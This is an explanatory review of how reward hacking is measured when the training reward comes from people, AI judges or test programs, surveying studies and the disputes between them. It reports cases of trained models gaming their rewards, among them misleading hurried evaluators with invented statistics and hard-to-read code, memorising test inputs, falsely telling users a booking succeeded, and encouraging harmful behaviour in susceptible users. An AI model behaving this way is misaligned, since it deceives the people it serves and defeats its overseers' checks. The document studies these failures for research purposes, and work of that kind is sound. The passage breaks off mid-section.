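# Measuring reward gaming on a common scale across human, AI-judge and programmatic rewards

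## What does it mean to measure reward gaming?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it produces. The model, called the policy, writes an answer or a piece of code. A person, another AI model or a computer program gives the output a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats.

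If the scoring has faults, the policy can sometimes earn more reward by exploiting them than by doing the task better. This is reward gaming, which most papers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Anyone watching could see the problem, but a glance is not enough to detect gaming in a long legal summary or ten thousand lines of code. In those cases, researchers score the same outputs again with a slower, more careful method and compare the two results.

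### Where the reward comes from

Developers use reinforcement learning after a language model has learned to continue text and follow instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main forms. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone and style, and the newer reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and coding.

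People give the reward when, for example, someone panicking about a presentation gets two replies from a chatbot, one blunt and one warm, and picks the one they think is better.

An AI judge is a language model that scores outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. A company training a model to write cover letters might have a judge check each letter for relevant experience and a clear opening. Judges are useful for tasks with many acceptable answers, where no program could check the output against an answer key.

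A verifier is a program that checks an output. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list of names, the verifier runs the function on a few lists and gives a reward of 1 if every result is right, and 0 otherwise.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) treats human, AI-judge and programmatic rewards as proxies for a true reward that nobody can access during training. So does the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026). Ackermann and colleagues also use "verifier" for AI judges that compare an answer with a known solution. This blurs the distinction between AI judges and programmatic rewards, which fail in different ways. A judge may give a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting, while a test suite misses errors it has no test for.

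### Why people's approval passes through a reward model

Policies seldom learn directly from human approval, because training needs far more scores than people can supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected a small number of human choices and trained a neural network, known as a reward model, to predict them.

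In their experiments people watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and said which clip was better. The network gave each clip a score r, and the fitting procedure adjusted the network until the scores predicted the recorded choices as well as possible, under the assumption that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

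Two clips with equal scores thus each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and a one-point lead raises a clip's chance to about 73%. The policy could then train on the network's scores, and people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. Chatbot developers use the same method with pairs of written replies instead of clips.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often group together as "human feedback": whether the output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what reward the automatic stand-in for that person gives it. Hurried people overlook subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their choices inherits these weaknesses and makes additional mistakes.

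A policy can game human feedback at two levels. It may exploit a flaw in the reward model that would not fool a person, as when a summariser's barely readable text scores highly for word overlap. Wen and colleagues regard this as less harmful, because people can recognise the bad output and reject it. The policy may instead exploit a weakness that the reward model shares with the people whose judgements it was trained to predict, in which case a person checking the output will also approve of it. A study that reports gaming of "human reward" has to state which level it measured.

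### The true objective, the proxy and the reference

The true objective is what the designers want. For the sorting function, it is correct behaviour on every list any user will ever supply, which nobody can observe. The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on, here a pass on a handful of visible tests. The reference is a measurement that takes more work to obtain and that researchers accept in place of the true objective, such as a pass on a hundred hidden tests. Papers often call the reference "gold".

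Each source of reward is usually checked against its own kind of reference. For human approval, the reference is a fresh evaluation by experts, or at least by people with more time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question about a long passage, while the evaluators whose approval the study measured had three minutes.

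For AI judges, the reference is usually a set of human labels. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models do the same job as the automatic metrics researchers have long used to grade generated text, so they should be checked against human raters, as metrics already are. He asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, using examples from SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments. The models matched the human label 70% to 74% of the time. The human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so inconsistent labels may explain some of the models' mismatches.

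For programs, the reference is a set of hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks, each with two test suites. In a database task, the visible tests check features such as joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them in a single query. The written specification requires everything the hidden tests check.

Zhao and colleagues then equate the hidden pass rate with the true objective. Many papers use this convenient shorthand, but hidden tests are still a finite list, and untimed readers can still be wrong.

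Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that researchers cannot, in general, save this expense by detecting gaming from the training record alone. Their proof concerns a pass/fail verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Consider two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The rewards are identical, so training proceeds in the same way, and no monitoring method that uses only the prompts, outputs and rewards can distinguish the two cases. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness. An engineer who reads an accepted program and spots the bug has such information, and is in effect acting as a reference.

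### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the standard formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In symbols, with J for the expected total reward, there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it isn't hackable, because whenever the robot's proxy reward rises, its true reward rises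 or stays the same.

The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues show that, when all possible policies are considered, including partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Almost any real reward is therefore hackable. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policy changes that training is very unlikely to produce, and they stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

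Laidlaw and colleagues object in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that a useful definition must also require the proxy to have been reasonable to begin with, and must set a threshold below which the true reward counts as low. Otherwise even the true reward with its sign reversed would count as a "hacked" proxy, though nobody would have chosen it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition as requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a baseline policy. Hacking then means that the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline policy.

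Both definitions give a yes-or-no answer. Measuring how badly a reward is being gamed requires a number, and the numbers in common use come from simple counts.

### The gap and two error rates

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers 100 questions, a proxy accepts or rejects each answer, and a reference then marks each answer correct or wrong.

| | Proxy accepts | Proxy rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
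| Reference: correct | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reference: wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The gap is the average proxy reward minus the average reference score on the same outputs. If the proxy accepts 80% of the answers and the reference accepts 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points.

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that the proxy accepts. Here it accepts 20 of 40 wrong answers, so the rate is 50%.

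The wrong-among-passes rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, here 20 of 80, or 25%. This is the figure to use when deciding how far to trust an answer that passed.

The same 20 answers produce all three numbers, but a reader who sees "20 points" in one paper and "50%" in another could easily think the second reward is worse. Papers also differ in their terms and definitions. Zhao and colleagues report a gap. Wang and colleagues define the gap as true reward minus proxy, which reverses the sign, so an over-rewarded output has a negative value. Wen and colleagues report a "false positive rate", which is a false-pass rate computed only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The "hacked share" of Moya and colleagues is a wrong-among-passes rate. Some studies use a fourth statistic, selection error, which is how often the proxy scores the worse of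 two outputs higher.

The gap can also miss the proxy's errors, because it is a difference of averages and errors in opposite directions cancel. If the proxy in the table had also rejected 20 of the 60 correct answers, it would have accepted 60 answers in all, the same number as the reference. The gap would be zero, even though the proxy still accepted half of the wrong answers.

### Error, exploitation and growth

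Every count so far includes any wrong answer that passes, whatever its origin. Some of these are honest errors. If the sorting function crashes on an empty list and the visible tests don't include one, the proxy fails to catch the error, but the policy did nothing to exploit that gap. A competent programmer who had never seen the tests could have made the same mistake. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that a coding agent asked to build a compiler had produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, a program with little purpose except to pass the tests.

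Both would fall into the same cell of the table. Moya and colleagues call every accepted wrong answer a "hack", and Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming, although the failures they describe range from memorised tests to features that each work alone but break when combined. The second kind may just be weak engineering. A gap can also widen without any exploitation. If the proxy in the table judged a weaker model that got only 20 of the 100 questions right, and still accepted half of the wrong answers, it would accept 40 wrong answers. The gap would double to 40 points because the model is less able.

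Change over training is more informative, as long as the questions and the reference stay the same. Here are two ways the invented example could continue. In both, the proxy still accepts every correct answer.

| | Before training | After, run A | After, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by proxy | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct by reference | 60 | 62 | 55 |
| Gap (points) | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| False-pass rate | 50% | 74% | 78% |
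| Wrong-among-passes rate | 25% | 31% | 39% |

Judged by reward alone, the two runs look equally successful. Run B matches the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the proxy rises while the reference falls. Run A does not, because the policy answers slightly more questions correctly than before, but a pass has become less trustworthy in both runs. Moya and colleagues show that correctness starts to decline, as in Run B, once the loss from accepted answers shifting towards wrong ones outweighs the gain from the verifier accepting more answers.

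*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real run of the second type. The policy had to explain the decisions of an access-control program by citing the factors behind them. One proxy rewarded explanations that cited enough factors to settle the decision, and did not penalise irrelevant extras. By the end of training the proxy score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The researchers could compute the true score exactly because the setting was artificial. The explanations had also changed in a way the proxy failed to penalise, with a typical late one citing eight factors when three settled the decision. A widening gap together with a visible change of behaviour is much stronger evidence of gaming than a gap at one moment. How fast a gap widens depends on how strongly training optimises the proxy, which *Scaling Laws for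 Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied for reward models.

Most published figures come from settings where no exact score exists. One study compares hurried approval with the verdict of people who had more time, another compares an AI judge with human labels, and another compares visible tests with hidden ones. Each can report a gap of 20 points, but the three gaps may not measure the same thing.

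## How is gaming measured when people give the reward?

To find out whether a policy is gaming human approval, researchers need both the quick judgment a developer would collect in practice and a slower, more trustworthy judgment of each output. If a company trained a model to summarise leases for tenants, the measurement would go as follows.

1. Before training, the model summarises a fixed set of leases. Ordinary raters spend a few minutes on each summary and say whether it is accurate.
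2. Other people judge the same summaries under better conditions. They may have more time, more expertise (a property lawyer) or more evidence (what happened to a tenant who relied on the summary).
3. The researchers compare the two sets of verdicts and compute the gap and the false-pass rate.
4. After training, the model summarises the same leases again. Both groups judge the new summaries without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

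If the raters approve more summaries after training but the lawyer does not find more of them accurate, the extra approval came from something other than accuracy.

The conditions in step 2 determine which faults the measurement can detect. A rater with an extra hour can check every date against the lease, but may not know that a clause is unenforceable. The lawyer knows that, but can't tell whether the tenant will regret signing.

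### An experiment with real evaluators

Wen and colleagues carried out all four steps with people as the quick raters. They trained policies on the automatic stand-in for human approval (R^train), then measured correctness (R\*) and the approval of real people with limited time (R^human).

The experiments used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model gets a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picks one of two answers and argues for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model writes a Python program to solve each one.

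The QuALITY experiments used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models and pick the better one.

The researchers had too few human evaluations for APPS to train a reward model, so they computed the reward automatically. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, and 0 otherwise.

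They checked this substitute by correlating it with human verdicts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between the full test suite and people's verdicts. Two easy tests therefore predicted a hurried person's opinion almost as well as a second hurried person did, and better than actual correctness did. This makes the reward a fair imitation of human approval, even though a program issued it. A policy that learned to pass easy tests and little else would be gaming both the program and the people.

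Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated outputs for QuALITY, and 10 engineering and computer science students evaluated outputs for APPS. The QuALITY evaluators had three minutes and could see the passage, while the APPS evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions, from before and after training. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an output. Evaluators stated their confidence that an output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

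For the slower verdict, Wen and colleagues used the answer key that untimed readers had set for QuALITY and the test suites supplied with APPS, which average 34 tests per problem, instead of fresh expert review. One advantage is that the people who set the key never saw the policy's persuasive argument, whereas an expert reviewing the output would read the same argument as the hurried rater. But the method only works for tasks whose right answer is already established. It also doesn't measure the quality of the argument, so a bad argument for the right answer counts as correct.

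Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Approval and the evaluators' mistakes both rose:

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluation error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-pass rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

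The error rate counts every mistaken verdict, including rejections of correct outputs. In the first column it ends above 50%, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because the scoring rule counted "unsure" answers about correct outputs as rejections.

A change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the rise in the false-pass rate, because the figures before and after cover the same questions. The rate could still rise without gaming if the remaining mistakes became subtler.

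Wen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both rounds, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause. In a control run, the researchers trained the policy directly on correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and the false-pass rate rose much less than it had under R^train. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the flawed reward must have contributed.

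Training also changed the outputs. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, sometimes defending answer A but concluding with answer B. After training they were consistent, and some included invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case the trained model's program fooled the evaluator and the original model's did not, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58.3%.

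### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented this as an accidental result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then checked the code and found two problems in the QuALITY setting.

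The first was that the training code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened text contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no in 86% to 88% of cases. The second was that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. Under these conditions, training could teach the policy little except persuasion.

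Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and asked the policy to justify its answer before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

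They then restored both faults while keeping the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text probably explains why the original policy never became more accurate. But the pattern they define as reward hacking, where the training reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. The missing text alone was not enough to reproduce the original result, so the change of model or prompt must have mattered too. This fits poorly with their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the two faults.

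In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that the repaired policy still gives would fool people. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they point out that it had no access to the story either. They did not retrain on APPS, where they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens. The cap might favour dense code that people struggle to read. One reason for these gaps was the compute required, as each QuALITY run occupied eight high-end GPUs for about three days.

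Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the setup as deliberate, arguing that realistic human evaluation involves limited information and that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues never mention the restriction in the published paper. The defence is also stronger for the reward model than for the policy, because a hurried rater may well judge an answer without reading the story, but that doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer.

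Nobody disputes that the human evaluators approved many more wrong answers from the trained models. But a competent developer's training might not produce such models, so the 24-point rise in the false-pass rate is a poor estimate of how much gaming human feedback normally causes.

### When the reward comes from users

Chandna and colleagues limit their criticism to training on feedback from paid annotators. They accept that training on feedback from users has already led real products to mislead people. Users react for free and without guidelines, and developers rarely pay anyone to check whether their reactions are justified.

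In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, which happens for roughly one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (none, moderate or aggressive) and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the version that gave it no weight, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts and the aggressive version 28% more. If the starting rate was close to one in a thousand, the larger increase amounts to about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

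The replies became more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, the model began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so adding these lines is a plausible way to earn hearts. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

This is good evidence of gaming, but it doesn't yield a gap. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models trained on expert annotations, not directly from experts. Nobody regraded the replies that had received hearts, and it isn't obvious what a "wrong" heart would be. Han and colleagues treat hearts as a proxy for satisfaction, partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

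Researchers can measure gaming with simulated users because they know what happened in each conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a booking assistant whose tool returned an error. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted it. After training on this feedback, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

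In another of their settings, a therapy-style chatbot, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The policy learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A study that reports only the overall figure could miss severe harm to such a small group. If each user rates one reply as good or bad, gaming that succeeds with all of the 2% moves the overall gap by at most two percentage points.

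Both findings depend on AI models playing the users, and another AI model scored most of the behaviours. Williams and colleagues argue that their results still matter if even a small share of real people give feedback as the simulated users did.

### Asking the same people again

A simple way to get a better-informed rating is to ask the same person again later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 online participants in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about the products because the product features were hidden. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

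| Feedback used to train the chatbot | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Given after seeing a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical ratings for immediate satisfaction, but the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, shows that they weren't equally good. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

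The same person gives both ratings, so differences in taste or strictness between raters can't produce the drop. But no participant used the chatbot as it was before training, so the human study can't show how much training contributed to the 1.09-point drop. Liang and colleagues did track changes over training in a simulation with an AI model as the user, where satisfaction rose while the value of the user's choices fell. AI models also supplied the feedback that trained both chatbots.

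### When experts regrade what others approved

Expert regrading is the most direct form of the method, but studies that apply it both before and after training are hard to find. Most apply it only once. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), physicians labelled AI-written medical answers as high or low in accuracy, and 300 people without medical training then rated them alongside answers written by doctors. The participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Lay approval would therefore be easy to exploit as a reward, but the study didn't compare answers from before and after training, so it can't show that any policy had exploited it.

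The same study supports the blinding in step 4. Experts gave AI-written answers significantly higher marks when they did not know where the answers came from. An expert who knows which outputs came from the trained model may let that knowledge affect the grades.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, regraded 500 user votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, users had preferred a reply claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The 52% measures selection error on the kind of votes used to train Wen and colleagues' general reward model. It is startling because two people picking at random between two replies would disagree only half the time. But Surge AI competes with free user votes as a source of training data, and it didn't publish how it chose the votes or who regraded them. The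 percentage therefore needs independent confirmation, though the examples are useful illustrations.

### How often experts agree with each other

All these comparisons assume that the slower verdict is close to the truth. If experts often disagree about the same output, some apparent rater mistakes may depend on which expert did the checking.

In recent studies, how often human graders agree varies widely with the task. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared physicians' scores on five kinds of clinical reasoning task. The physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time on one set of patient-management cases but only 67% on a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point scoring sheet. Buckley and colleagues warn that findings from a small panel may not hold with different graders. On less standardised work, agreement can be close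 to what guessing would produce. Experts comparing pairs of AI-written research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) agreed only 58% of the time, but the test had only ten pairs.

Raw percentages can also flatter the experts. If two physicians each mark 90% of answers wrong without reading them, they will still agree 82% of the time by chance. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

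κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If those two physicians agreed on 90% of answers, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether answers were correct agreed 80% to 89% of the time, but kappa was between 0.56 and 0.66.

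Expertise can still make a large difference to how much people agree. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writing experts and lay readers compared the same passages. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 to 0.67 among the experts but only 0.07 to 0.22 among the lay readers. The experts shared a standard at least in part. A reward built from the lay readers' choices would have reflected little besides individual taste.

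The largest of these analyses, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), covers 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians in HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians check AI health advice against set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most of the disagreement was specific to the case, and differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they grade, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Replacing one physician with another would therefore not remove the disagreement, but having several physicians grade each output would average out some of it.

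Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over borderline ones. This is partly a result of the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas estimated quality from the same verdicts. The pattern still matters when comparing outputs from before and after training. If training turns obviously wrong outputs into plausible ones, as Wen and colleagues observed, those outputs fall in the range where experts are least reliable, so a single expert's verdict may be less trustworthy after training than before.

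Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. An expert panel that sees the patient's full history should therefore give a more consistent reference than one that sees only the chatbot's reply.

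## How is gaming measured when an AI model gives the reward?

An AI judge can score every output in a training run, far more than human graders could manage. Researchers check whether a policy is gaming the judge by comparing the judge's scores with human labels for a sample of the same outputs. Human labels are expensive, so the samples tend to be small, and several recent studies use stronger AI judges instead of people.

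### Checking a judge against people

Suppose an AI judge scores how harmful a chatbot's advice is. Researchers draw a sample of replies, and several people rate each reply without seeing the judge's score. The researchers then measure how often the judge agrees with the people and how often the people agree with one another. A judge that matches people 75% of the time is poor if people match each other 95% of the time, but about as good as another person if they match each other only 76% of the time.

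Cohen's kappa, in its basic form, treats every mismatch alike, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as much disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the difference into account:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement is calculated from pairs of ratings of the same reply, and chance disagreement from pairs drawn at random from the whole sample. If the squared difference averages 0.4 for the same reply and 2.0 for random pairs, alpha is 1 − 0.4/2.0, or 0.8. Values of 1 and 0 mean the same as for kappa.

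Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used alpha to check a judge on the outputs of trained policies. They trained 11 fairly small language models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as taking up smoking. One AI model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how far each reply encouraged the harmful plan or, for political questions, echoed the user's views.

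The three authors then rated 150 replies without knowing which policy had written each reply, when in training it appeared or what score the judge had given it. They held out one author at a time and used the average of the other two as the reference. Across all the replies, the judge agreed with the reference almost as closely as the held-out author did, with an alpha of 0.786 compared with 0.807.

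| Setting | Alpha, held-out author | Alpha, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 0.723 | 0.680 |
| General advice | 0.796 | 0.640 |
| Political questions | 0.767 | 0.844 |
| All 150 replies | 0.807 | 0.786 |

The overall alpha is higher than the alpha in any single setting because pooling the settings widens the spread of ratings. The wider spread raises the disagreement expected by chance, which raises alpha even though nobody rates more carefully.

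The judge also did worse on general advice than the pooled figure suggests. It ranked those replies well but scored them too leniently, giving an average harm score of 2.5 out of 5 where the authors gave 3.3. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a constant offset cancels out when they compare users who want encouragement with users who don't. That is reasonable, but their sample can hardly test it, because only 8 of the 150 replies went to users who didn't want encouragement.

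The researchers used human ratings to check only the judge that measured harm. They had no human labels for the judge that gave the reward, and compared it with another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models' satisfaction scores were within one point on a ten-point scale for only 12% of replies, compared with 82% for the harm scores. The study is therefore good evidence of how harmful the trained policies became, but it can't show how far the reward differed from what real users would have given.

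### Why agreement changes during training

How often an AI judge agrees with people depends on the outputs it is judging, and training changes those outputs. Suppose a judge accepts wrong replies when they sound confident but otherwise agrees with people. If 5% of a model's replies are confidently wrong before training, the judge agrees with people 95% of the time. These replies earn full reward, so training may make them more common. If they grow to 40% of replies, agreement falls to 60%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

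*PROBE* (2026) describes training an AI auditor to expose rule-breaking by AI agents that use software tools. A judge decided whether an agent had broken certain rules, and its verdicts contributed to the auditor's reward. During training, the number of violations the judge reported for one rule, about making changes without confirmation, rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the same rule more strictly confirmed none of them.

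Two of the paper's authors also labelled 208 cases covering four rules and disagreed on only one case. People could evidently apply the rules consistently, so vague wording is unlikely to explain the judge's rising count. The program might still be too narrow and miss real violations. Human labels from early and late in training would be the best way to check whether it does.

A larger experiment with human voters used reward models in place of AI judges. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues trained nine versions of one starting model, each on the choices of a different reward model. People then compared the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. Five versions scored above the starting model, and the other four scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error.

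Of the measurements made before training, the best predictor of the votes was how often a reward model picked the reply that people preferred from a pair. How well it ranked whole chatbots predicted almost nothing. On difficult prompts, for instance, one reward model ranked chatbots almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.95) but picked the preferred reply only 57% of the time, and the version trained on it finished just below the starting model. With only nine reward models, the correlations between these measurements and the votes are rough, but the result makes sense because training depends on choices between individual replies.

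A reward model's score in its weakest categories also predicted the votes better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, however good the reward model is elsewhere.

### Picking the best of several outputs

A judge can be right about most outputs and still choose poorly between them. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a hard question and only one is right. The judge accepts the right answer and 5 of the 99 wrong ones. It has judged 95 of the 100 answers correctly, but a random pick from the six it accepted will be wrong five times out of six.

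Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate replies from similar models. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with quality scores supplied with the dataset. The correlation was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. But GPT-5's top-scoring reply was the best one by the dataset's scores only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random.

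Landesberg also reports how much the judge's choices improved quality:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best reply − quality of random pick).

The judge recovered 21% of the possible improvement. A judge that always picked the best reply would score 100%.

The correlation of 0.47 was misleading because most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. If a judge gives 90 to every reply to an easy question and 40 to every reply to a hard one, its scores may track quality well across the whole dataset, but they don't help choose between two replies to the same question. When Landesberg compared only replies to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. If each tie counts as half an error, the judge's selection error was about 45%, compared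 with 50% for random choice.

On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge which of two replies was better cut the selection error from about 40% to 19%, though some pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which made the task easier. In a stricter test with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each reply separately.

The mix of candidates can change how good a judge appears. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad replies to the main dataset, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good replies apart. A developer who validates a judge on good and terrible outputs together may therefore greatly overestimate how well it will guide training.

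Landesberg did not train any policies, so these errors are not evidence of gaming. They still matter for training because GRPO, the algorithm Eshuijs and colleagues used, generates several outputs for each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If the judge ranks those outputs badly, the policy learns from the wrong differences.

### Tracking a judge's mistakes through training

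Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked AI judges' mistakes over whole training runs. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

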